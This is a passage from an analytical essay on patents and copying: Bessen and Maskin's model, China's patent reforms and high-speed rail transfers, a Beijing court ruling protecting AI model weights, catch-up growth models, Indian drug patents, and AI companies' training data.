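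With patents, a firm that has just made an invention can shut out its rival. It can then expect to earn 10 from that invention and 10 from one more, minus 2 for research, for a total of 18. If it licensed the rival, the two firms together would earn 6 from each of four inventions, minus 8 for research, for a total of 16. The patent holder would therefore do better to refuse, even if it could collect all the rival's profit as a licence fee. Refusing reduces the expected number of further inventions from three to one.

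The result depends on how valuable the inventions are.

| Value of each invention | Expected further inventions without patents | Expected further inventions with patents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 |

If an invention is worth only 5, competition leaves too little to pay for research, which is the usual argument for patents. If it is worth 20, the patent holder gains by licensing its rival, so both do research even with patents. Patents reduce invention only for inventions whose value falls between these.

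An inventor can profit from being copied. If each competitor earned 4.5 from an invention instead of 3, it could expect 9.5 in the middle case, compared with 8 for a firm working alone. Bessen and Maskin use this result to explain why Apple ran full-page newspaper advertisements in 1981 welcoming IBM to the personal computer market.

They also cite Bell Laboratories' transistor patents, which Western Electric offered to license to anyone from 1953 for a 2 percent royalty. One of its executives explained that the company could not make all the technical contributions itself. Western Electric dropped the royalty in 1956 as part of an antitrust settlement, so it was not acting only out of generosity.

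The 2009 version gives a different reason why licensing fails. A patent holder does not know how much research would cost its rival, so it may set a fee that only a rival with low costs would pay. In that version, patents do more harm than good on average if valuable inventions are common enough and high research costs are rare enough.

### American software after stronger patents

American courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s. Until then, software makers had relied mostly on copyright, which stopped rivals from copying a program but not the ideas in it. By 1995 the patent office was granting about 7,000 software patents a year.

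If patents encouraged research in the usual way, the firms that took out the most should have raised their research spending sharply. In the 2000 version of their paper, Bessen and Maskin examined the ten American companies with the most software patents in 1995, along with two wider groups of computer and related firms. Research spending as a share of sales levelled off in the late 1980s and may have fallen. Because competition had hit mainframe makers hard, Bessen and Maskin also checked small and new firms, and found no increase there either. Bessen and Hunt, in *An Empirical Look at Software Patents*, found that firms with more software patents spent less on research relative to their size, mainly in industries known for strategic patenting.

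This evidence is suggestive at best. Bessen and Maskin expected patents to do damage gradually, but a flat trend would also fit if patents had little effect on research. Most software firms did not use patents. Bessen (2012), in *A Generation of Software Patents*, cites a survey in which only 24 percent of software startups held patents in 2008, although 67 percent of those with venture capital did.

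The best evidence on the other side comes from a study by the economists Josh Lerner and Feng Zhu, which Bessen also describes. It found that after courts narrowed copyright protection for user interfaces, firms that depended on interface features took out more patents and slightly increased their research spending. Bessen replies that interface features are rarely a large part of a software product, and that neither this study nor his own with Hunt can rule out other explanations.

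The theory also depends on how hard copying is. Bessen and Maskin assume that a newcomer must invest in skills or equipment, or at least needs time to enter the market. They accept that if copying were instant and free, rivals would drive the inventor's revenue to zero, and some protection would be essential.

Xerox's experience doesn't fit well with the claim that inventors can profit from imitation. In the example above, the two competitors share the market equally, whereas Apple's Macintosh succeeded and Xerox's Star did not. Walker wrote that federal law offered copyright holders no relief "for commercial disappointment". Xerox kept inventing, but by 1995 it was receiving more than twice as many software patents as Apple.

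## China's move from copying to enforcing patents

Japan moved from copying technology to protecting it before China did. It adopted a lasting patent law in 1885 and let foreigners take out patents from 1899. American companies such as General Electric registered thousands of patents there before the Second World War. After the war, Japanese firms licensed foreign technology, as Sony did with the transistor, and also copied it. Peng and colleagues describe Japan in the 1960s as a global leader in counterfeit goods. The Japanese patent office took thirty years to grant Texas Instruments its patent on the integrated circuit, the basis of the computer chip, and Japanese firms used that time to build a chip industry.

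Texas Instruments still did well out of the patent. Manta and Ottervik point out that Japan's chip industry had grown so much by the time the office granted the patent in 1989 that the royalties were much larger. Japan's interests had also changed, because its companies now owned valuable patents and foreign film studios and faced new rivals in South Korea. In the 1990s its government began working with the United States for stronger protection. Manta and Ottervik doubt that Japanese firms ever infringed as widely as the American press claimed, because those firms had been inventing on their own since before the war.

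### A patent law for a country with few inventions

China passed its first modern patent law in 1984. Since 1963, its rules had stressed sharing inventions freely and had offered inventors little. According to Manta and Ottervik, the new law was meant first to persuade foreign companies to bring in technology, then to encourage Chinese invention, and eventually to protect Chinese inventions abroad. The government could also license a patent to anyone who showed a need for it.

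China had few judges who could apply such a law. In 1982 the Ministry of Justice announced that 57,000 army officers had received brief legal training before joining the courts. The share of judges with law degrees rose from 7 percent in 1995 to 56 percent by 2006.

China has revised its patent law four times. Hong, Edler and Massini (2022) examined each revision article by article in *Evolution of the Chinese Intellectual Property Rights System* and concluded that the motives for revising the law changed over time.

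| Revision | Main changes | Main motive, according to Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Patents for chemicals, new rules on compulsory licences | An agreement with the United States |
| 2000 | More power for courts, including orders before a lawsuit begins | Entry to the World Trade Organization |
| 2008 | Higher fines, wider scope, clearer procedures | The government's plan to make China more innovative |
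| 2020 | Higher damages, longer design patents, extra time for drug patents | More invention at home and better enforcement |

Chemicals were also the last important field that Switzerland protected, in 1907, and it too acted under foreign pressure. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which bound it to TRIPS.

A patent owner in China can sue in court or complain to a government office, which may settle the dispute or punish the infringer. China began to set up intellectual property tribunals inside ordinary courts in 1993. In 2014 it opened three specialised intellectual property courts, and by 2019 it was planning as many as 19 more, according to *China's Record on Intellectual Property Rights Is Getting Better and Better* (Huang and Smith, 2019).

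### Strong laws and weak enforcement

Economists often measure the strength of patent law with an index devised by Juan Carlos Ginarte and Walter Park. Park (2008), in *International patent protection*, extended it to 2005 and added China. A country can score up to 1 on each of five points:

- the kinds of invention it will patent, from drugs to software
- how many of five international treaties it has joined
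- how long its patents last, compared with a standard of 20 years
- which of three legal remedies it offers, such as court orders before trial
- whether it avoids restrictions such as compulsory licences

Every item has a fixed value. Signing TRIPS adds a fifth of a point, for example, and allowing patents on chemicals adds an eighth.

China's score rose from 1.33 to 2.12 in 1995, 3.09 in 2000 and 4.08 in 2005, when it was slightly ahead of New Zealand's 4.01. Park's table gives the first figure as an average for 1960 to 1990, but China had no patent law for most of that period, so it presumably describes the late 1980s. Later writers sometimes date it to 1985.

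Few patent owners would have preferred a Chinese court to a New Zealand one. The index records which remedies the law offers, so a country gets full marks for a remedy even if its judges never grant it. Papageorgiadis and Sofka (2020), in *Patent Enforcement Across 51 Countries*, built a separate index of enforcement, scored out of 10.

| | Patent law, 1995 (out of 5) | Patent law, 2005 (out of 5) | Enforcement, 2005 (out of 10) | Enforcement, 2017 (out of 10) |
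|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.12 | 4.08 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| New Zealand | 4.01 | 4.01 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| South Korea | 3.89 | 4.33 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Japan | 4.42 | 4.67 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.88 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

China's enforcement score was 4.0 in 1998, so by this measure enforcement did not improve while the law was improving fastest.

The enforcement index depends heavily on reputation. A general index of perceived corruption makes up 70 percent of its court component, while the share of cases that patent owners win makes up only 2 percent. The enforcement index could therefore miss improvement in specialised patent courts if the rest of the legal system stayed much the same.

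Lawsuit records suggest that Chinese firms do use the courts. Peng and colleagues report 38,945 civil intellectual property cases in China in 2010, compared with 6,658 in the United States, and in most of the Chinese cases both sides were Chinese. The total includes trademark and copyright disputes, and a country with more infringement will naturally have more lawsuits. But firms would hardly file so many suits if they expected nothing from them. Damages can hardly have been the motive, since the average award was about 190,000 yuan ($30,000), which might not cover the legal costs.

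Weak enforcement was partly a choice. Fake Olympic merchandise disappeared from sale during the 2008 Beijing Games, when the government wanted it gone. China also defended its leniency at the World Trade Organization between 2007 and 2009. The United States wanted China to prosecute all counterfeiting, but China insisted on prosecuting only cases above a certain scale, and the United States did not win.

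China has since raised penalties. The 2020 copyright revision, for instance, increased the maximum damages that a court can award without proof of actual loss from 500,000 yuan to 5 million. Huang and Smith also report that foreign plaintiffs have done better than Chinese ones in the specialised courts' patent cases. This is encouraging, although foreign companies may sue only when they have a strong case.

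The Beijing Intellectual Property Court alone resolved nearly 29,000 disputes in 2025 (Cao, 2026, *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*). But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *International IP Index* (2026) ranks China 25th of 55 economies, with about 55 percent of the possible score, which is close to the Asian average and far below the 91 percent average of the top ten. The Chamber lobbies for American companies, so it probably judges protection by what those companies want.

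### High-speed trains

China's railways went through most of the sequence in about ten years. Lin's *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* describes how the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, decided rather abruptly in 2004 to obtain foreign technology on a large scale. Alstom of France, Siemens of Germany, Bombardier of Canada and Kawasaki Heavy Industries of Japan signed transfer contracts with China's two main train makers, CSR and CNR. The contracts covered everything from engines to signalling.

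According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, a foreign company had to sign a transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer, hand over key technology and put a Chinese trademark on the finished trains. The State Council, China's cabinet, also required it to pass on later improvements. The foreign companies could have refused, but the ministry was buying for a whole national network, and any company that refused would have left that market to its three rivals.

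CSR and CNR got training and help with production as well as blueprints, while East German engineers working from stolen documents had no comparable teaching. According to China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track*, Siemens built three trains in Germany and 57 in China, and trained 1,000 CNR engineers. Kawasaki helped build trains and teach engineers in China as part of a $740 million deal.

CSR's later trains ran faster than the Kawasaki model they were based on, and soon both Chinese companies wanted to sell abroad. This angered Kawasaki. Harada Takuma, who worked on the project for the company, complained in Fortune's *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train* (2013) that the licence allowed China to use the drawings and expertise only for trains at home. "We had a legal agreement; we felt safe," he said. The Chinese authorities replied that China had built on Japanese and German technology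 to develop its own trains, and they were applying for patents abroad.

Both sides could be partly right. A patent on an improvement gives its owner no right to use the older technology underneath, so CSR could have made real inventions and still have needed Kawasaki's permission to export them. Whether it did depends on the wording of the contract and on how much of Kawasaki's design remained in the exported trains. Unlike the American firms that lost trade secrets to spies, Kawasaki had agreed to hand over its technology, and its complaint was that CSR had broken a promise about how it would be used.

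The transfer did help Chinese invention beyond the train makers. A 2015 version of Lin's study found that knowledge spread more strongly where universities already did good research in the relevant fields. This fits the evidence from East Germany, where stolen information helped most in the industries that were least behind.

The effect on the original suppliers is harder to judge. In 2015 China merged the train makers CSR and CNR into a state-owned company, CRRC, which has about 95 percent of the Chinese market, according to ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021). ITIF estimates that foreign train makers would have earned twice as many American rail patents if CRRC had held 15 percent of the world market instead of 70 percent.

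This estimate deserves considerable caution. ITIF campaigns against Chinese industrial policy, and the calculation seems to assume that foreign companies would have won most of CRRC's sales in China. But China might not have built so much railway at foreign prices. The estimate also leaves out whatever CRRC invented. Even if it is right, it does not separate the effect of the transferred designs from that of subsidies and purchasing rules that favoured Chinese firms. Those subsidies and rules could have hurt foreign train makers even if they had never shared their designs.

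### The American complaint

The American government argues that China has kept taking technology while improving its laws. It accuses China of stealing trade secrets and of making foreign companies share technology with a Chinese partner in return for market access. Huang and Smith cite reports that theft alone costs the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody knows the figure. The espionage cases that Kao and Tadepalli collected, most of which benefited China, are firmer evidence.

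The United States has also objected to China's preference in government purchasing for products whose intellectual property was first registered in China. Peng and colleagues quote a 2010 report by the US Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator, that criticised this preference. Under such a rule, a foreign company could comply fully with Chinese patent law and still lose the sale.

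Huang and Smith think Americans exaggerate forced technology transfer. In a survey by the US-China Business Council, only 5 percent of member companies said China had asked them to transfer technology, and the issue ranked 24th of 27 concerns. Joint ventures with Chinese firms fell from two-thirds of foreign investment in China in the late 1990s to less than a third by 2019. A law passed that year also prohibits forced transfer, although Huang and Smith accept that it was unclear how officials would apply it.

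The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Most companies in China make nothing that the government badly wants, so an average over all of them reveals little about industries like high-speed rail, where all four suppliers had to transfer technology. The survey also misses companies that stayed out of China because of demands for their technology. The decline in joint ventures is more persuasive, because China gave up some of its bargaining power when it stopped requiring them in many industries.

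Huang and Smith also point out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan appeared regularly on the American list of offenders until their income per person reached about $20,000 to $25,000. At market exchange rates, China is still well below that. If it follows the same path, American complaints should continue for some years even if enforcement keeps improving. The complaints have already spread to AI, where American officials accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models.

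### American pressure or Chinese inventors

Peng and colleagues expect China to switch from copying to enforcing patents out of self-interest, as they think the United States did, and they link the switch to income. A poor country has few inventions to protect, and in a middle-income country most firms still compete by imitating, so both prefer weak rules. As the country grows richer, more of its firms stand to lose when others copy them, and they begin to lobby for protection.

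Huang and Smith largely agree. They accept that outside pressure matters but expect China's own incentives to matter more. They conclude that an American policy of slowing Chinese innovation would also weaken China's reason to protect anyone's inventions.

Manta and Ottervik add that China wanted a patent law for its own purposes from the start. They also think Chinese companies, like Japanese ones before them, collect patents partly to defend themselves against lawsuits. In 2016 the phone maker Xiaomi agreed to buy 1,500 patents from Microsoft. Bill Gates had planned a similar defence for Microsoft in 1991.

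No single explanation fits the dates of China's patent reforms. China extended patents to chemicals in 1992 because the United States insisted, when Chinese chemical firms had little of their own to protect. It made the large revision of 2000 to meet the terms of joining the World Trade Organization. If Chinese inventors had been behind these changes, enforcement should have improved along with the laws, but it did not. American pressure seems to have been much more effective at getting laws passed than at getting judges and officials to apply them.

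Chinese firms' demand for patent enforcement explains the period after 2008 better than pressure from the US government, which did not make Chinese companies sue each other. Hong and colleagues found that the number of infringement cases in courts and government offices stayed fairly low from 2004 to 2008 and then rose substantially.

Outside pressure continued even then. Hong and colleagues attribute the 2020 revision to domestic aims, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce credits Chinese reforms to the trade agreement that the two governments signed that January. Both are probably right about different parts of the law, since American negotiators had wanted the new drug patent rules.

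The state's plans complicate the argument that inventors demanded patent protection. In 2010 the government set a target of 2 million patent applications a year by 2015, and local subsidies encouraged firms to apply. In 2016 Chinese applicants filed for as many patents as Japanese and American applicants combined, but many of these patents may be worth little, so the total is poor evidence that inventors wanted protection. The lawsuits are better evidence, because firms get no subsidy for losing them. China's leaders wanted more patents before most Chinese firms had much use for them, whereas in the United States authors and publishers demanded the 1891 copyright law from a reluctant Congress.

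### A court protects an AI model

Chinese courts have also begun to protect AI models from copying. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, in a case that China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes as probably the first of its kind in China.

Douyin had a model that turned users' photos and videos into animated characters as they filmed. It had trained the model on characters drawn by artists, paired with pictures of real people. B612, a photo app run by the company Yiruike, then introduced a similar effect. Douyin sued, claiming that Yiruike had copied the model's architecture (how its parts connect) and its parameters (also called weights).

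The court compared the two models and found them nearly identical, including the data in individual layers. Two companies that train models separately can produce ones that do the same job, but the weights would almost never be the same. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences and lost.

The court ruled for Douyin under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law rather than copyright law, relying on Article 2, which requires businesses to compete honestly. It reasoned that Douyin had spent heavily on the model and gained an advantage from it, and that using the model's architecture and parameters without permission violated the industry's accepted ethics.

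This kind of protection is less predictable than a copyright or a patent, because it depends on what a judge considers dishonest. But it covers model weights, and Douyin did not need to register anything. A company that caught a Chinese rival running a stolen copy of its weights could make much the same argument. Douyin's model was small and specialised, though, and Douyin is Chinese, so the ruling leaves open how a court would treat an American company with a frontier model. It also doesn't settle how a court would treat a rival that trained a new model on Douyin's outputs, since that model would have different parameters.

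## When strong protection helps a country that is catching up

China strengthened its patent law in steps from 1984, while many of its firms kept copying. Economists have asked whether a poorer country gains from strengthening protection gradually. In *Stage-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights* (2013; published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2014), Chu, Cozzi and Galli built a growth model based on China's example and concluded that a country should start with weak protection and strengthen it as it nears the technological frontier.

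### A model of catching up

The model divides time into periods of about twenty years and the economy into many industries. In each period, a local inventor first improves an industry's product. A foreign firm with newer technology may then arrive and take the whole market from the inventor. Finally, a local imitator may try to copy.

What the imitator adds depends on who holds the market. If the local inventor still holds it, the imitator adapts more advanced foreign technology from other industries, which brings the industry up to date and drives the inventor out. If a foreign firm holds the market, the imitator can copy only what that firm already uses, so it takes a share of the profit without adding new technology.

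The government chooses how strong protection is, which in the model means how expensive copying is. Stronger protection reduces imitation, which helps the local inventor. It also attracts foreign firms, since they lose less profit to imitators, and this hurts the local inventor. If *f* is the chance that a foreign firm takes over an industry and *e* is the chance that an imitator succeeds where no foreign firm has, the inventor loses the market with probability

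p = f + (1 − f) × e

Stronger protection raises *f* and lowers *e*, so *p* could rise or fall. Chu and colleagues assume that entry is hard enough for foreign firms that *p* always falls. Without that assumption, protection above a certain level would reduce local invention, because foreign firms would crowd it out. They defend the assumption with a survey by Park, who judged that most countries had not reached that level.

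The country's technology then grows by

growth = p × g* / a + γ

Here *g\** is the growth of the technological frontier, *a* is the country's technology as a share of the frontier, and *γ* is the improvement from local invention. Inventors do less research when they are likely to lose the market, so *γ* shrinks as *p* rises.

The result depends on *a*, because the same foreign technology is a larger improvement for a country that has little of its own. In a country at a tenth of the frontier, the technology adds ten times as much growth as at the frontier. Losing access to foreign technology therefore greatly reduces growth in a country far behind the frontier, while a country near the frontier has more to gain from its own inventors.

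Chu and colleagues chose numbers that resemble China in 2005, when its output per worker was 11 percent of the American level. With those numbers, their formulas give the comparison below. The first column uses the level of protection they calculate would have been best for present and future Chinese consumers. In the second, copying is about twice as expensive.

| | Best protection for China in 2005 | About twice as strong |
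|---|---|---|
| Chance that a local inventor loses the market | 99% | 69% |
| Yearly growth at 11% of the frontier | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Yearly growth at 80% of the frontier | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The stronger of these two policies gives faster growth once the country passes about 54 percent of the frontier. The first column shows an extreme policy, under which local inventors almost never keep their market and their work accounts for about 5 percent of China's growth.

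A growth rate of 7.5 percent a year is close to what China achieved, but this is weak support for the model, because Chu and colleagues were free to choose several of the numbers. The numbers also break one of the paper's conditions, which is meant to keep the follower behind the frontier. With these values, a country that shut out all foreign technology would still grow by 48 percent in twenty years, while the frontier grew by 35 percent, and would eventually overtake it. The exercise is best read as an illustration, which is how Chu and colleagues describe it.

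Another result is that the best protection for a follower is weaker when the frontier moves faster, because there is more to gain by copying. When Chu and colleagues let the government in their model favour local firms in court, local inventors benefit too, because this deters the foreign firms that would displace them. In that version, the government should favour local firms more as the country gets richer. The United States did the opposite when it abolished its higher patent fees for foreigners in 1861.

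Chu and colleagues also assume the government keeps its promises. They note that a government would be tempted to promise strong patents, wait for foreign firms to bring in their technology, and then let local firms copy it. Foreign firms that expected this would stay away. Kawasaki made a similar complaint about its train designs, though it concerned a contract rather than patents.

### Patents and growth in 92 countries

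To see whether the pattern held outside the model, Chu and colleagues studied 92 countries between 1970 and 2005. They measured patent law with the Ginarte-Park index, which is available every five years. Their equation is

growth = δ₀ + δ₁ × IPR + δ₂ × (IPR × RLP) + δ₃ × RLP + other factors

Growth is the rise in income per person over the following period. IPR is the country's patent score, and RLP is its output per worker as a fraction of the US level. The other factors are schooling, trade, economic freedom, lasting differences between countries, and events that affected all countries at once.

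In words, growth depends on the strength of patent law, and also on that strength multiplied by how productive the country already is. One extra point on the patent index changes growth by

δ₁ + δ₂ × RLP

Chu and colleagues found that δ₁ was negative and δ₂ positive. Stronger patents were associated with slower growth in countries far behind the United States and faster growth in countries close to it. The effect changes from negative to positive where RLP equals −δ₁/δ₂.

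If δ₁ were −0.02 and δ₂ were 0.05, which are invented numbers, the turning point would be 0.4, or 40 percent of American productivity. An extra point on the index would then reduce growth over the next five years by about 1.5 percentage points in a country at China's 11 percent, and raise it by 3 points in a country level with the United States.

A straight line like this allows the effect to change in only one direction as countries get richer. Falvey, Foster and Greenaway (2004), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Economic Growth*, let the relationship change at certain income levels. In their sample of 80 countries, stronger protection went with faster growth in poor and rich countries, but not in those in between. They suggest that the poorest countries copy little, so they lose little by forbidding it and may attract foreign technology, while in middle-income countries stronger protection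 hurts firms that are good at copying.

Hwang, Wu and Yu (2016) reach a compatible theoretical result in *Innovation, Imitation and Intellectual Property Rights in Developing Countries*. In their model, protection tends to fall as a poor country starts to develop and rise again later, as its firms switch from imitating to inventing.

This seems more plausible than a steady rise from the very bottom, because copying takes skill. Stolen information helped East German industries least when they were furthest behind. If so, TRIPS gave its longest exemptions to the countries least able to use them for copying, although those countries could still gain by importing cheap copies made elsewhere.

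### What the copied countries lose

Chu and colleagues assume that the follower cannot affect how fast the frontier advances. They say it is still debated how protection in poorer countries affects invention in richer ones. Economists usually study this question using models with two regions, a North that invents and a South that imitates.

Helpman (1993), in *Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights*, split the effect of tighter protection in the South into four parts: the prices at which the regions trade, where goods are made, how many products exist, and when people consume. In his model, the South loses because Northern firms keep their monopolies for longer, which makes its imports more expensive, and because production stays in the high-wage North when the South could make the same goods more cheaply.

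The North does not necessarily gain. Tighter protection encourages Northern firms to invent more at first. But the North also keeps making its older products for longer, which takes up workers who could have done research, so invention slows in the long run. Helpman concluded that if anyone benefits, it is not the South.

*International Protection of Intellectual Property* (Grossman and Lai, 2004) examines why the North protects inventions more strongly. In their model, each government chooses its own patent policy. Patents make goods more expensive for a country's consumers, but they earn profits for its inventors and encourage new products. In a country with few inventors, most of those profits go abroad. If its market is also small, its patents add little incentive to invent, so it does better to let other countries pay for research. Nineteenth-century Switzerland was in roughly this position.

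Since each government ignores the benefits its patents bring to people abroad, governments acting alone protect too little for the world as a whole. Grossman and Lai found that countries can solve this problem without adopting identical laws, and that identical laws would not guarantee a solution. Stronger protection in the South could raise world income but leave the South worse off unless the North compensated it.

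The United States had the most to gain from the TRIPS agreement, according to a 2001 estimate by Phillip McCalman cited in *Harmonization of Patent Protection* (Bond and Lin, 2004). McCalman estimated the payments that the agreement would move between 29 mostly developed countries. Only six came out ahead, and the American gain was almost six times the next largest. The estimate counts only these payments, not any inventions that the extra profit paid for.

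*In Support of the TRIPs Agreement* (Jakobsson and Segerstrom, 2012) presents a model in which stronger protection in the South leads to more invention in the North and more technology transfer to the South, and makes Southern consumers better off in the long run. Jakobsson and Segerstrom disagree with the view that the agreement harms poorer countries.

The disagreement is largely about how technology reaches the South. If it arrives mainly when local firms copy it, as in Helpman's basic model, protection slows its arrival. If multinational companies bring it, as Jakobsson and Segerstrom assume, protection speeds its arrival because those companies worry less about being copied. Chu and colleagues allow for both. Foreign companies brought China its high-speed trains, but most poor countries' markets are too small for them to trade access for technology in this way.

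### A hundred and fifty years of patent reforms

Lerner (2002), in *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, tested whether stronger patents lead to more invention, using 177 policy changes across sixty countries, such as changes to what people could patent, how long patents lasted and how much they cost. He compared how many patents residents applied for before and after each change.

Counting only applications at home would be misleading, because more people will apply when a patent becomes cheaper or more useful, even if they invent nothing new. Lerner therefore also counted the applications that each country's residents made in Great Britain, where the reform in their own country did not change the patents on offer. Strengthening protection had few positive effects on either count. The effect was larger in richer countries, which fits the model of Chu and colleagues, and in countries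 whose protection had been weak before the reform.

Countries choose when to change their laws, which makes all such comparisons difficult. A government may strengthen patents because its inventors are doing well and lobby for protection, as American authors lobbied for copyright in the 1880s. Invention would probably have risen anyway, but researchers could wrongly credit the reform. Lerner tried to deal with this by using only the part of each change that he could predict from other circumstances. Chu and colleagues used earlier values of their variables, which helps less, because a country that is catching up may have been strengthening its laws for years.

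Reforms that outsiders forced on a country look like a better test, since local inventors did not choose the timing. *In the name of TRIPS* (2021) compares Latin American countries, which had to strengthen their laws to meet the agreement, with developed countries, which mostly already complied. The changes had no clear effect on the total number of patents in either group, and seemed to benefit mainly inventors living in developed countries.

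*Intellectual Property Protection and Growth* reports, using data from 38 countries between 2000 and 2005, that research-intensive industries grew faster in the developing countries that had raised their protection more. Comparing industries within the same country helps rule out explanations such as a general economic boom. But five years is a short period, and an industry can grow because a foreign company has opened a factory, even if local firms invent no more than before.

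Forced reforms also make it hard to tell whether stronger protection helps. The United States put the most pressure on countries whose copying was hurting American firms, such as Japan, South Korea and China. Firms in those countries were often about to become inventive, so their success would have coincided with the pressure even if the new laws did nothing.

A country's laws can also be stronger than their enforcement. Chu and colleagues argue that errors in the Ginarte-Park index do not matter if they stay constant, because their method removes lasting differences between countries. But the error for China changed, because its laws improved much faster than their enforcement. If this happened in many poor countries, the regression measures the effect of passing laws rather than stopping copiers.

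Comparing cities within one country avoids part of this problem. In *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation*, Fang, Lerner and Wu (2015) studied Chinese state-owned companies that were privatized. These companies invented more afterwards, and the increase was larger in cities that protected intellectual property better. The same national patent law applied in every city, so the difference probably came from how local courts and officials enforced it. Cities with stronger protection may also have had other advantages, such as better universities. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that enforcement can encourage invention in a country still catching up.

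### Drug patents and India

Drugs are a useful test because they are costly to invent, easy for a chemist to copy and central to the argument over TRIPS. In a 2007 study, Yi Qian compared each of 26 countries that introduced drug patents between 1978 and 2002 with a similar country that had not. She measured invention by American patents, research spending and drug exports, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

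Qian found that drug patents increased domestic invention only in countries that were richer, better educated and economically freer. She also found signs that strengthening protection beyond a certain level reduced invention. Chu and colleagues cite her study as evidence for the crowding-out effect that they assume is absent in their main results.

India is the best-known case. A 1970 law, in force from 1972, ended patents on drugs and left only short patents on the processes for making them. An Indian company could then sell any drug in India if it found a different way to make it. Foreign companies supplied about two-thirds of the Indian drug market around 1970 and about a quarter by the early 2000s.

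Indian firms became very good at inventing new ways to make drugs, but they developed few new drugs. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of three HIV drugs to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for about $350 a patient per year, when the patented versions cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. So India's weak patents helped patients in many other countries, an effect that models of a single country leave out.

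TRIPS required India to restore drug patents by 2005. Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia tried to estimate the cost in advance for one group of antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones. In a 2006 paper, they calculated that removing the Indian versions from the market would have cost the country about $305 million a year, roughly half the sales of the wider class of antibiotics. Patients would have borne most of the loss. The foreign patent holders would have gained far less than patients lost, partly because the government regulated prices.

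The actual effect seems to have been much smaller. Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal reported in 2016 that when a drug received an Indian patent, its price rose by only 3 to 6 percent on average, and the amount sold and the number of companies selling it changed little. Prices rose more for newer drugs and for those made by only one firm.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the 2006 paper's scenario, every Indian copy of an established drug disappeared, but the new law let companies already selling a drug continue if they paid a royalty. India also refused patents on minor changes to known drugs. Its Supreme Court rejected a patent on the cancer drug Glivec on these grounds in 2013, ruling against Novartis, whose predecessor had opposed Swiss patents in 1883.

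The larger Indian drug companies greatly increased the share of their sales they spent on research after 1995, as they prepared for the new law. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because they were also starting to sell cheap copies of off-patent drugs in the United States, which took research and regulatory work. India has still produced few entirely new medicines.

The Indian case fits the first half of the theory better than the second. Weak protection helped a poor country build a drug industry. It is harder to judge whether 2005 was the right time to strengthen protection, because India as a whole was still far behind the frontier while its best drug makers were much closer.

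In Chu and colleagues' model, each country has one distance to the frontier and one strength of patent protection. Real countries are closer to the frontier in some industries than in others, and patent laws affect which industries people invent in, as evidence from the nineteenth-century world's fairs suggests. Switzerland dealt with this by leaving chemicals out of its first patent law. TRIPS generally forbids such exceptions, so a country now has to strengthen protection in all its industries at the same time.

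### Why a company is different from a country

Much of this theory applies poorly to a company that copies a competitor, especially in AI. The assumption most likely to fail is that the copier has no effect on the frontier. When two AI companies sell to the same customers, every customer the copier wins reduces the leader's income for research. In the formula, this would lower *g\**, leaving the copier less to copy.

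*State-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2006) models companies within a single economy that has many industries, each with a leader and followers. Without permission to copy, a follower can catch up only by making the same inventions itself. In this model, the best policy protects a leader more when it is far ahead than when its rivals are close behind, because the prospect of stronger protection later gives companies with a small lead a reason to extend it.

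Chu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for followers. In their model, a country far behind should copy freely, whereas in Acemoglu and Akcigit's, a company far behind should face stricter rules. The results differ mainly because Chu and colleagues maximise the welfare of the copying country, while Acemoglu and Akcigit maximise that of an economy that includes both the leader and the copier. People who cite the history of poor countries for or against AI companies therefore need to say whose welfare they are considering.

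Some of the model's other assumptions would fail too. In the model, some firms invent and others copy, but an AI company usually does both with the same staff, so copying might free people for original research or stop them from learning how to do it. All patents expire at the end of each twenty-year period, so the model leaves out the problem Bessen and Maskin saw in software, which was having to license older inventions to build on them. Copying brings in only the newest foreign improvements or, in an extended version, closes part of the remaining gap, but someone who stole a frontier AI model's weights could close most of the gap to that model at once.

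In the model, a country also adopts strong protection partly to attract foreign firms. If a leading AI company refuses to serve a country, stricter enforcement there would not attract it, so the country would have one less reason to enforce.

In the model, a faster-moving frontier calls for weaker protection, so the fast pace of AI may strengthen the case for copying, but only if copying does not slow the frontier. Even then, the case holds only for the follower, since a leader facing the same fast-moving frontier would want stronger protection.

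Finally, a government in the model sets one level of protection for everyone, so a country that wants to protect its own inventors also has to protect foreign ones. A company doesn't face that trade-off, because it can argue for loose rules on the material it takes from others while using contracts to impose strict rules on its customers.

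## AI companies that trained on others' text and restrict their own outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, trained their models on other people's text, mostly without asking. Both now forbid customers to train competing models on those models' output. Authors and publishers have spent three years in court over the training, but judges have said much less about the ban.

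### What the companies took

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, about 60 percent of that model's training mix came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 22 percent from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16 percent from books and 3 percent from Wikipedia. Later models also learned from large amounts of code that people had posted online.

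The web pages used for training included news articles. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers now suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. Some of the books used for training came from pirate libraries, websites that share copies without the owners' consent. Anthropic and Meta both downloaded books from them.

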